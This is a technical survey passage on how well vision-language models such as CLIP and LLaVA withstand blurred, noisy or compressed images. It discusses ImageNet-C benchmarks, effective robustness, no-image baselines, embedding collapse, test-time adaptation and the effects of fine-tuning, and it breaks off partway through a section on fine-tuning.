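# Robustness of vision-language and multimodal models to corrupted images

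## How vision-language models read an image, and what counts as corruption

Vision-language models are neural networks that relate images to text. Some sort photographs into named categories or find the image that fits a caption. Others write text, which lets them describe scenes, transcribe receipts and answer questions. In use, the images they receive are often dark, out of focus, heavily compressed or shrunk until the text is illegible. Researchers call this accidental damage corruption, and a model is robust to it to the extent that its answers stay correct as the image gets worse. A related problem is that many models still answer when the image is too poor to support any answer.

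Most vision-language models follow one of two designs. A CLIP-style model scores how well an image and a piece of text match. A multimodal language model takes an image and a question and writes a reply. Multimodal language models usually contain the image encoder from a CLIP-style model, so this section starts with CLIP.

### Matching pictures to captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. A batch of N image-caption pairs has N² possible pairings, of which only N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N. Cosine similarity measures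 how nearly two vectors point the same way, and is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

The same matching ability lets the model classify images without training on labelled examples of the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", the text encoder turns the sentences into vectors, and the model picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector.

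Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but this simplified example uses two. The image vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the class vectors are (0.8, 0.6) for dog, (0, 1) for cat and (1, 0) for car. All have length 1, so the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, which is 0.96 for dog, 0.80 for cat and 0.60 for car. To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a constant learned in training and applies a softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a constant of 10, dog gets 81%, cat 16% and car 2%.

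Now suppose noise in the photograph moves the image vector to (0.28, 0.96). The similarities become 0.80, 0.96 and 0.28, and the classifier wrongly returns cat at 83%, slightly higher than the probability it gave its earlier answer. It has to divide all the probability among the names on the list, which doesn't include "unreadable".

On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. Radford and colleagues altered CLIP's training images only by resizing them and taking random square crops. They did not deliberately add noise or blur, so any degraded images in the training data were already that way on the web.

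### One image through a multimodal language model

LLaVA, an open model used in many robustness studies, has one of the simplest designs. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how it processes an image. Software crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches, and CLIP's image encoder then produces one vector per patch. In LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the square measures 336 × 336 pixels and each patch 14 × 14.

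Those vectors are in the wrong format for a language model, which takes as input vectors like the ones it uses for words. A small set of layers, called the projector, converts them into visual tokens. The projector is a single matrix in the original LLaVA, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), and a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5. The language model receives the 576 visual tokens followed by the tokens of the question, and it generates its answer one token at a time.

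Newer models mostly keep the same three parts but change the proportions. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses an encoder from the SigLIP-2 family, accepts images of varying size and compresses each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). An 896 × 896 image becomes 784 tokens by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). Google's Gemma 3 takes an image of the same size and averages its 4,096 patch vectors down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). By division, one visual token represents a square 14 pixels wide in LLaVA-1.5, 32 in Qwen3-VL and 56 in Gemma 3. A short word in small print fits inside a 56-pixel square, which is one reason resizing schemes matter so much for text.

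In this design the language model receives patch vectors from an image encoder, not pixels. If blur changes those vectors, the language model has only the changed vectors and the wording of the question to work from. The encoder also mixes information between patches before passing them on, so a smear in one corner can alter vectors elsewhere, and traces of a lost patch can survive in its neighbours.

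A few recent models drop the encoder and feed lightly processed patches straight to the language model. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared matched families of models trained with and without an encoder, and found that the early layers of the language model take over the encoder's role when it is removed. The encoder-free models needed more computation to reach the same loss on image-and-text data. This gap narrowed with scale, but more slowly for reading text and captioning than for science questions. The comparison used ordinary data, so it doesn't show which design is more robust to corrupted images.

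### Corruption, natural shift and adversarial perturbation

Treating different kinds of unfamiliar images as one problem has caused confusion. Corruption is non-adversarial damage, such as noise, blur, fog, compression, or bad resampling. Natural shift means that the test images are different but nobody has modified them, as with sketches in place of photographs or household objects shot from odd angles. An adversarial perturbation is a change, often too small to notice, computed to make a particular model fail.

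Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference between the first and the last in a pair of formulas. For a classifier f, an image x with correct label y, and corruptions c that occur with some real-world frequency, corruption robustness is an average:

E over c of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Adversarial robustness is a minimum, taken over every perturbation δ smaller than some budget b:

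min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

The average describes bad luck and the minimum describes an enemy. A model can do tolerably on the first and terribly on the second.

The line between corruption and natural shift is less clear. A photograph blurred by camera shake is unmodified, but it has lost detail just as a corrupted one has, so it makes more sense to group it with corruption. The distinction still matters because robustness to one often doesn't carry over to the other. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions and found that in many cases robustness to synthetic changes transferred little or not at all to natural ones. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, reached opposite conclusions about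 CLIP's robustness to the two kinds of change.

### The ImageNet-C template

Most corruption studies copy the method Hendrycks and Dietterich used to build ImageNet-C. They applied 15 types of simulated damage, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation images. This produced 75 damaged versions of the validation set, all with the original labels.

| Group | Corruptions and their everyday causes |
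|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian (low light), shot (the graininess of light itself), impulse (bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion (a fast-moving camera), zoom (a camera rushing towards its subject) |
| Weather | snow, frost on the lens, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Severity levels are settings in a program, and the same level may not be equally hard across corruption types. Fog, for example, tends to hide an object more than extra brightness does. To account for this, the benchmark's summary score is calculated by adding up a classifier's errors over the five severities of each corruption, dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an older network, and averaging the 15 results. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better. The published images also carry light JPEG compression, so even the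 images meant to show only noise have some compression damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers to keep these corruptions out of training, since they wanted to measure how a model handles corruptions it was not trained on.

ResNet-50 scores 76.7 on this scale, which means it makes about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images. It improves more on clean images, where it cuts the error rate nearly in half, from 43.5% to 23.9%.

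### Effective robustness

Models that are more accurate in general tend to be more accurate on damaged images too, so raw accuracy on a hard test set reflects both general accuracy and robustness. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% on standard images to 75% on shifted ones, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted images, even though it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5.

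Their remedy is to ask what an ordinary model of the same standard accuracy would have scored. They plotted standard against shifted accuracy for 78 ImageNet classifiers that had no special robustness training. Once both axes had been rescaled to stretch out the extremes, the points fell close to a straight line. That line is β, a function from standard accuracy to expected shifted accuracy. Effective robustness is the distance above it:

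effective robustness = acc_shifted − β(acc_standard)

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs collected by the original method. An ordinary model that scores 75% on ImageNet would therefore score about 63% on ImageNetV2, so β(0.75) is about 0.63. CLIP models lose about 6 points, so one that scored 75% on ImageNet would score about 69% on ImageNetV2. Its effective robustness would be 0.69 − 0.63 = 0.06, or 6 points, compared with zero for the ordinary model.

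A model with high effective robustness is not necessarily useful. On a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet among the ResNet-50 models, that training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average. These models were well above the trend line because their accuracy on the original test set had also fallen, which lowered the shifted accuracy that the line predicted for them. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in shifted accuracy itself, which they call relative robustness. Calculating effective robustness also requires scores on both test sets from many ordinary models, and a new benchmark with a handful of entries has too few to fit a trend.

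### Answers that do not need the picture

Question answering adds a complication, because a model can guess some answers from the question alone. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "yes" was right for 87% of questions beginning "Do you see a" in the first large visual question answering dataset, and "tennis" was right for 41% of those beginning "What sport is". A model given only the questions reached 48% accuracy, against 60% for the best model that also received the images. A model's language prior is what it can guess from the question and general knowledge, without the image. Goyal and colleagues rebuilt the dataset to pair the same question with two similar images that had different answers, and the question-only score dropped to between 41% and 43%.

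The standard check is the no-image baseline, in which the model answers the same questions with the image removed. The difference between its scores with and without the image estimates how much the image contributed. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) used this baseline in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* to test six open models, which answered 40–69% of a set of source questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it.

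On widely used benchmarks, models can often answer a much larger share of questions without the image. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, gave five recent models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. The models got 66.7% right on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge. Yuan and colleagues then filtered out 40.7% of all the questions as answerable from text. Answer format probably explains part of the contrast with Singla's result, since models can rule out some of the options in a multiple-choice question. On the Vietnamese exam questions of *VMMU* (2025), commercial models without the visual evidence still scored 51%, twice the chance rate, partly by elimination and partly from subject knowledge.

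If a model can score 51% on a benchmark from the text alone, destroying the image completely may lower its score only to about 51%. A small drop in score as corruption increases is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust.

The no-image baseline can be misleading. If a model scores the same with and without the image, the task may not require the image, or the model may fail even with it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a task on which three models scored 0% in both conditions. In the same study, Gemma 4 31B scored 100% on a multiple-choice volume task without images, because the fixed answer layout allowed shortcuts. The baseline score also depends on how the prompt is worded. In *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5.1 mostly scored lower when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when given only the question.

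Language priors only partly explain why models keep answering correctly when much of the visual information is removed. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted 75% of the visual tokens at random, and two of their models lost only about 3% on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in the picture. They list redundancy among the tokens and the sufficiency of coarse cues as other possible explanations. These must account for much of the result on POPE, because without any image the scores fall to about 50%, which is chance for a yes/no question. One model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 96% normally and 81% with three-quarters of the picture blacked out, so it kept about two-thirds of its margin above chance.

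Some answers that survived corruption were inferred from the scene. When Lan and colleagues blacked out only the pixels of the object they were asking about, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" 90% of the time, down from 96%, although the object's outline and surroundings remained. A kitchen makes a refrigerator likely whether or not one is visible. The image triggers this language prior, so the no-image baseline cannot detect it.

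### Ways of putting the question

No single experiment isolates the effect of realistic image damage. Software can blur a picture without changing anything else about it, but the blur may not resemble a camera's. Photographs that were poor when taken have real damage, but they also tend to show different things from good ones. Researchers therefore use several kinds of study, each suited to a different question.

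| Kind of study | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot comparison: test CLIP-style encoders as they come | Does training on web images and captions bring robustness by itself? |
| Before-and-after fine-tuning: test one model on either side of further training | Does specialising a model cost it robustness? |
| Controlled corruption: damage the image or video and repeat the question | How much accuracy does a given kind and severity of damage cost? |
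| Removal of the image: send a blank, pure noise or nothing | Which answers depended on the picture? |
| Self-report: ask about image quality, or allow the model to decline | Does a model's output reveal that the evidence is poor? |
| Real capture: use photographs and scans made in bad conditions | Do results from simulated damage hold for the real thing? |
| Changes to preprocessing: vary cropping, resizing and tiling | How much harm does the model's own pipeline do? |
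| Closed-loop trials: let a robot act on degraded camera images | Do small errors wash out or build up over a task? |
| Internal intervention: alter or swap signals inside the model | Does the fault lie in the encoder or in the language model? |
| Training trials: train with degraded images and test again | Which remedies work, and on what kinds of damage? |

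## CLIP-style encoders tested without further training: natural shifts against corruptions

Testing a CLIP-style encoder zero-shot shows how much robustness it gets from training on web images and captions alone. CLIP does well on drawings, paintings and unusual photographs, often far better than classifiers trained on ImageNet, but it scores lower than those classifiers on blurred or noisy images. It also scores lower on clean images, so how much of the gap is due to corruption depends on the measure.

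### Gains on natural shifts

When Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP in 2021, they compared it with ImageNet classifiers on seven natural-shift datasets. The drop in accuracy from ImageNet's own test photographs to these datasets was up to 75% smaller for zero-shot CLIP models than for ImageNet classifiers. One reason they gave is that a classifier trained on ImageNet can learn patterns that hold only in ImageNet, which a zero-shot model can't do because it isn't trained on that dataset.

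Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to the variety of its training images. They examined five possible causes: the size of the training set, the source of its images, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching image-text pairs together. Only the source of the images made much difference. Models they trained on ImageNet photographs with the original Flickr captions were about as robust as ordinary ImageNet classifiers. On this account, CLIP recognises a drawing of a strawberry because its training images, taken from the web, include many drawings, and captions help mainly by making it practical to train on such a varied collection.

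Wang and colleagues extended the comparison with a benchmark called RoZ, which covers the same seven natural shifts, three sets of artificially altered images and eleven adversarial attacks. They paired CLIP models with standard ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture. Two of the pairs were ResNets and two were vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches.

CLIP's gains were largest on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 60.51% there, compared with 35.05% for the standard ResNet-50, although the standard model scored higher on ImageNet, 76.13% to 59.85%. On sketches, CLIP scored 35.46% and the standard model 22.20%.

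Elsewhere the gains were less consistent. Wang and colleagues write that CLIP beat the standard models on every natural shift except ImageNetV2, which is true of their ResNet scores but not their transformer scores. CLIP's ViT-B/32 was ahead only on renditions and sketches. It was 15 points behind on ImageNetV2 and slightly behind on the other four sets, which include video frames and objects shot from odd angles. The ResNet results on ImageNet-A also overstate CLIP's advantage. The dataset's creators chose photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, so the standard ResNet-50 scores 0.81% there almost by construction. CLIP's most dependable advantage is therefore on changes of style, which fits the idea that the advantage comes from varied training images.

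### The same encoders on corrupted images

On ImageNet-C, CLIP has no such advantage. The table gives accuracies from the appendix of Wang and colleagues' paper, averaged over 15 corruptions and five severity levels. Each cell lists the standard model first. The last column shows accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones.

| Architecture | Clean images (standard / CLIP) | ImageNet-C (standard / CLIP) | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy kept |
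|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% / 59.9% | 39.2% / 26.7% | 37 / 33 | 51% / 45% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% / 62.3% | 44.1% / 32.1% | 33 / 30 | 57% / 51% |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7% / 63.4% | 50.8% / 40.3% | 28 / 23 | 65% / 64% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2% / 68.4% | 60.1% / 43.9% | 24 / 25 | 71% / 64% |

The standard model scored higher than CLIP in 59 of the 60 pairings of four architectures with 15 corruptions. The exception was ViT-B/32 on snow, where CLIP scored 34.3% and the standard model 31.5%. With ResNet-50, the standard model's lead ranged from 6 points for reduced contrast to 21 points for JPEG compression. The JPEG gap is odd because CLIP was trained on web images, many of which are JPEGs.

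The standard ResNet-50 also beat CLIP's ResNet-50 on the other two sets of altered images. On Stylized ImageNet, which repaints photographs with the textures of paintings, it scored 20.2% and CLIP's scored 12.7%. ImageNet-P alters an image in small steps and measures how often the model's answer changes between neighbouring frames, with AlexNet again set at 100. The standard ResNet-50 scored 58 and CLIP's scored 114, so CLIP's answers were less stable than AlexNet's.

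Wang and colleagues searched automatically for the best words to put in front of each class name, but this raised the ImageNet-C accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 only from 26.7% to 27.5%. They conclude that the image vectors limit performance much more than the wording of the prompt does.

### How much of the deficit is due to corruption

CLIP is about 15 points less accurate than the standard models on clean images, which accounts for most of its deficit on ImageNet-C. With ResNet-50, the gap is 16 points on clean images and 12.5 on corrupted ones. CLIP loses fewer points than the standard model in three of the four pairs, but keeps a smaller share of its clean accuracy in all four. Neither measure is obviously right, because CLIP's lower clean accuracy gives it fewer points to lose but also tends to reduce the share it keeps.

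Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy under distribution shift with what the trend among ordinary models predicts from its clean accuracy. Comparing two models gives a rough check without fitting that trend. CLIP's ResNet-50x16, a larger relative of ResNet-50, scores 70.7% on clean images and 41.4% on ImageNet-C, while the standard ResNet-50 scores 76.1% and 39.2%. The CLIP model is less accurate on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones, so if the standard ResNet-50 is close to the trend, the CLIP model is above it. But Wang and colleagues themselves describe CLIP's effective robustness as comparable to that of the standard models, and its relative robustness as considerably lower.

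Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, are more favourable to CLIP. They compared 33 CLIP models with 28 standard ImageNet classifiers on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C, and describe the CLIP family as effectively robust. To look for a reason, they used the Fourier transform, which splits an image into wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Phase carries most of the edges and outlines, so a person can still recognise a photograph after its amplitudes have changed. They replaced the amplitudes of one photograph with those of another in 100 small steps and recorded how much each model's predictions fluctuated. For the CLIP models, this fluctuation strongly predicted accuracy on shifted images, often accounting for 90% or more of the variation.

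However, each of their 33 models was made by averaging the weights of a zero-shot CLIP model with those of the same model after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The proportions varied, and all 33 came from only three original models. The result therefore doesn't establish how robust CLIP is without any ImageNet training.

The transformer pairs in RoZ are also weaker evidence than the ResNet pairs because their comparison models may not have been trained on ImageNet alone. Wang and colleagues describe the comparison models as trained on ImageNet, but 84.2% is high for a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, and many public versions were first pretrained on a much larger labelled set. If these were too, the pairs compare two kinds of large-scale pretraining. A smaller problem is that RoZ gives the clean accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 as 68.4% in one place and 66.9% in another. With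 the lower figure, CLIP would lose slightly fewer points than the standard model.

Of the two classifiers, the standard model is the better practical choice because it has better absolute scores, provided that its 1,000 categories are the ones the user needs. Whether web training makes a model less sensitive to corruption is a separate question, and the evidence that it does is mixed and clearly weaker than for natural shifts.

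### What the training data contained

Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP did well on natural shifts partly because its training data included some of the test images or near copies of them. Fang and colleagues instead point to the diversity of the training data, meaning that it contains drawings in general.

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set, so Wang and colleagues used YFCC100M, a public Flickr collection that supplied part of it. They used a CLIP image encoder to find test images that closely matched something in YFCC100M, removed them and tested again. Accuracy fell on ImageNetV2, a natural shift, and rose on Stylized ImageNet. They took this as a sign that overlap with the training data had raised accuracy on ImageNetV2.

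This is weak evidence for their suspicion. ImageNetV2 is the only natural shift on which CLIP did worse than its standard counterpart in every pair, so overlap there can't explain the large gains on drawings and paintings. Removing the images most similar to the training data may also make the test harder, even if the model memorised nothing.

Wang and colleagues suspect that corrupted images, by contrast, are missing from the training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *LAION-C*. They searched LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. They also built a set of deliberately outlandish distortions, such as photographs redrawn as bent vertical lines. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION was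 about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from the new set.

A few matching pictures do not show how common severely damaged images are in LAION, and CLIP's training data may differ from LAION. Still, if exposure to some blur and noise were enough for robustness, an encoder trained on LAION should perform well on ImageNet-C.

### An open version of CLIP at the highest severity

*Uniformity First* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami, 2025) found that OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, lost most of its accuracy on severely corrupted images. A ViT-B/16 version trained on LAION scored 66.97% on ImageNet and 74.36% on ImageNet-R, which is easier in that it has only 200 classes. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, it averaged 23.06%. It scored 54.8% under brightness changes, 11.8% under glass blur, and between 6% and 8% under the three kinds of noise.

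These figures look much worse than the 43.9% in RoZ, but most of the difference comes from the severity. Adachi and colleagues also report accuracy at each level:

| Severity | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.0% | 56.1% | 48.5% | 42.1% | 32.9% | 23.1% |

The five corrupted levels average 40.5%, close to the RoZ figure for OpenAI's model of the same architecture. Even the mildest level lowers the score by 11 points.

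Adachi and colleagues then tried to improve accuracy by naming the corruption in the prompt, as in "a photo of a [class name] corrupted by [corruption name]", with ten synonyms for each corruption. Average accuracy fell slightly, to 22.70%. Combining 80 general-purpose prompts, including "a bad photo of a [class name]", raised it only to 23.97%. In *BATCLIP*, Maharana, Zhang and colleagues (2024) likewise found that prompts meant to suit the images made no drastic difference across four CLIP encoders.

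One possible reason is that CLIP often can't match a corruption to its name. When Adachi and colleagues tested it on choosing among the 15 corruption names, it was right 23.5% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. It identified 79% of foggy images and 76% of motion-blurred ones, but fewer than 1% of those with impulse noise. Confusion between similar-looking kinds of noise may explain some of these errors. Failure to match corruptions to their names can't be the only reason, because naming the corruption also lowered accuracy for fog and motion blur, which CLIP usually identified correctly.

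### Image vectors that crowd together

If prompts can't repair the damage, the fault probably lies in the image vectors. Adachi and colleagues measured how widely the vectors spread out, using a quantity called uniformity loss:

uniformity loss = average over pairs of images of exp(−‖z₁ − z₂‖²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are two image vectors, each of length 1. The pair contributes 1 if the vectors are identical, since the distance between them is zero, and about 0.14 if they are at right angles, where the squared distance is 2. A high loss therefore means the vectors are bunched together, which makes the images harder to tell apart.

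The loss was 0.513 on ImageNet, 0.715 on average over ImageNet-C and 0.855 under Gaussian noise. If all pairs were equally far apart, these values would correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.67, 0.83 and 0.92. So under heavy noise, photographs of unrelated things get nearly the same vector. Not every kind of error comes with this crowding. On ImageNet-A, the model got only 32.9% of the photographs right, but the loss was 0.538, close to its value on ImageNet. These hard photographs get distinct vectors that are nearer the wrong class names.

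To explain the crowding, Adachi and colleagues start from the fact that processing can't add information about the original scene. Let X be the clean image, X′ the corrupted one and Z the image vector computed from X′. Writing H for entropy, a measure of how varied or uncertain something is, they derive

H(X | X′) + H(Z) ≤ H(X) + H(Z | X)

As corruption gets worse, X becomes harder to reconstruct from X′, so the first term grows. H(X) is fixed by the original images. If H(Z | X) also stays about the same, the room left for H(Z) shrinks, and the vectors become less varied. Random noise could break that assumption by giving the same clean image a different vector each time. The inequality also sets only an upper limit on variety, and the encoder may not have been near that limit, so the inequality makes the crowding plausible but doesn't prove that it had to happen.

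*Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) describes a similar effect, called variance collapse, and divides it into two parts. Between-class variance measures how far each class's average vector is from the overall average, and within-class variance measures how far images are from their own class's average. Both fell steadily as severity rose, for every corruption tested.

Their explanation is that the encoder also represents the corruption, and this takes up room in a vector of fixed length. In a simplified model with two classes, they give the vector four ingredients: a class signal of strength μ², irrelevant detail such as background (d), a change that the corruption makes to every image alike (δ²), and random noise (n). With severity s, the variances are

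between-class = μ² / (μ² + d + s²δ² + s²n)

within-class = (d + s²n) / (μ² + d + s²δ² + s²n)

In an invented example with μ² = 4, d = 4, δ² = 6 and n = 2, the between-class and within-class variances are both 0.5 on clean images. At s = 1 the denominator doubles to 16, so the between-class variance falls to 0.25 and the within-class variance to 0.375. At s = 2 they are 0.10 and 0.30. The remainder, 0.60 at s = 2, is common to all corrupted images and carries no information about their class.

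Other work supports the idea that encoders represent damage to an image. A study by Ramos and colleagues, as cited in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), found that visual features systematically reflect how a camera took an image and how software processed it, and that these traces can outweigh the image's content. CLIP could represent corruptions and still fail to name them, because noise can push image vectors in a consistent direction that no text prompt matches.

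The two accounts are closely related because, for vectors of length 1, the average squared distance between pairs is twice the total variance. A rise in uniformity loss and a fall in total variance are therefore nearly the same observation. Bao and colleagues also separate the variance into between-class and within-class parts. Over 76 settings of CIFAR-100-C, a corrupted version of a 100-class benchmark of small images, accuracy correlated at 0.98 with between-class variance, 0.94 with total variance and 0.86 with within-class variance.

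The last of these figures is a reason to interpret the other two cautiously. Tighter classes should make classification easier if nothing else changes, yet accuracy was lower when classes were tighter. Rising corruption severity lowers all of these quantities together, so a high correlation can't show which of them causes the errors. Testing that requires spreading the vectors out again and seeing whether accuracy recovers.

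### Spreading the vectors out again

Three methods do this by test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model during use with unlabelled test images only. In each case the published figures for ImageNet-C at severity 5 show a gain:

| Method | What it adjusts | Encoder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnInfo, from Adachi and colleagues | small matrices added to the image encoder's attention layers | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 23.1% | 27.1% |
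| BATCLIP, from Maharana and colleagues | normalisation parameters in both encoders | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| Mint, from Bao and colleagues | normalisation parameters in the image encoder | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 39.6% | 47.0% |

UnInfo makes predictions more confident and lowers the uniformity loss, which spreads the vectors apart. It gives more weight to this spreading when predictions are uncertain and similar, and shifts weight towards confidence as they become distinct. A slowly changing copy of the model acts as a teacher and keeps the updates stable.

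In an ablation, raising confidence alone left accuracy at 0.2%, because the model became sure of wrong answers. Adding the teacher raised it to 25.5%, the uniformity term to 26.1%, and the shifting weights to 27.1%. Adachi and colleagues got 26.8% with a different objective that has no uniformity term, and they credit the combination of parts for the gain. These results give only modest support for uniformity as the cause of the failure.

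BATCLIP provides a cleaner test of the variance account. It groups each batch of images by the model's predicted labels, averages the vectors in each group, and pushes these averages apart. It also pulls each average towards the text vector of its class and raises the model's confidence. Maharana and colleagues designed it to adapt both encoders and align images with text, but pushing the averages apart produced nearly the full gain, raising accuracy from 24.5% to 30.1% with no other objective. Pulling images towards text, used alone, lowered accuracy to 22.8%. The same pattern held on two corrupted sets of small images. Spreading the classes apart therefore does recover accuracy, as the variance account predicts.

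Mint is designed to increase between-class variance directly. The true labels are unknown, so it too relies on the model's predictions, and it keeps running averages from earlier batches to make up for having few examples of each class. This lets it work on one image at a time, with 45.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Bao and colleagues measured between-class variance on CIFAR-100-C using the true labels and found that it had risen along with accuracy. Mint also moves the text vectors towards the running averages, so not all of its gain comes from changes to the image encoder.

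Adachi and colleagues ran all three methods on the same OpenCLIP encoder. Mint reached 29.1%, BATCLIP 27.3% and UnInfo 27.1%. UnInfo was the steadiest. Under defocus blur, it raised the unadapted model's score from 28.3% to 31.5%, while Mint lowered it to 24.9% and BATCLIP to 22.5%. UnInfo also raised the score on clean images slightly, from 67.0% to 67.8%.

All of these gains are small compared with the accuracy lost to corruption. BATCLIP's encoder scored 67.7% on clean images, so adaptation recovered about a seventh of the loss. Some of the rest may be unrecoverable, because the corruption has destroyed the detail that identified the object. In other cases the detail survives but the encoder fails to use it. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-based classifier on labelled examples of their own distortions, its accuracy on the vertical-line images rose from 51.2% to 93.6% in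 a 16-class task.

Adaptation also slows the model down. In tests by Adachi and colleagues, UnInfo cut the speed from 300 images a second to 74 and needed almost nine times as much memory, while Mint ran at 161 images a second. The main experiments used one type of corruption at a time, whereas a phone or website receives a mixture. UnInfo in particular needs batches that are representative of the images to come.

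### Newer encoders

SigLIP 2, the family that includes Qwen3-VL's image encoder, appears to share CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared it with CLIP on ImageNet-A and on images with misleading text or other confusing content, and found SigLIP 2 more robust in nearly all cases. A version of CLIP hardened against adversarial attacks did worse than ordinary CLIP on some of these sets, including ImageNet-A, where it scored 34.2%. These images don't test resistance to blur, noise or compression, so the comparison doesn't show whether SigLIP 2 shares CLIP's weakness there.

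CLIP models differ in how well they handle corrupted images. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* reports that Tu and colleagues tested 84 of them under ten corruptions and found that the encoder's architecture strongly affects sensitivity to blur. In RoZ, CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 26.7% on ImageNet-C and its ViT-B/16 scored 43.9%. A newer encoder could therefore easily do better than the ones in these studies, but a high score on sketches or unusual photographs is not evidence that it does.

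## Before-and-after tests of fine-tuning

A CLIP-style encoder can classify images without labelled examples, but most users with a particular task have some, and further training on them, called fine-tuning, usually raises accuracy. To measure its effect on robustness, researchers test an encoder on standard and shifted images, fine-tune it on a labelled dataset and repeat the tests. The architecture and pretraining stay the same, which removes the main uncertainty in comparisons between CLIP and separately trained classifiers. But each result depends on the dataset and training settings, and changing the learning rate can turn a large loss of robustness into a small one.

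### Higher accuracy, less robustness to natural shifts

Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder on ImageNet (*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, 2025). Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 83.7% on ImageNet, but fell from 76.4% to 65.0% on the paintings and sculptures of ImageNet-R and from 51.6% to 40.0% on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A.

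Accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose from 62.0% to 73.9%, but effective robustness fell even there, from roughly 6 points to 2, measured against the 12-point drop typical of ordinary classifiers.

Training only the final classification layer can have a similar effect. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) report that this raised a larger CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% but lowered its average accuracy over five natural shifts from 73.3% to 71.8%. They also found that higher learning rates could improve accuracy on the target task while greatly reducing it on shifted images, so a developer who checks only the target task can miss the damage.

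### Feature distortion and LP-FT

In 2022, Ananya Kumar and colleagues proposed an explanation for why fine-tuning can make a model less accurate on images unlike its training images. Fine-tuning often starts with a new classification layer whose weights are random. While that layer is still wrong, training also changes how the encoder responds to patterns in the training images, to compensate for the layer's errors. The encoder's response to other patterns stays the same and no longer fits the classification layer.

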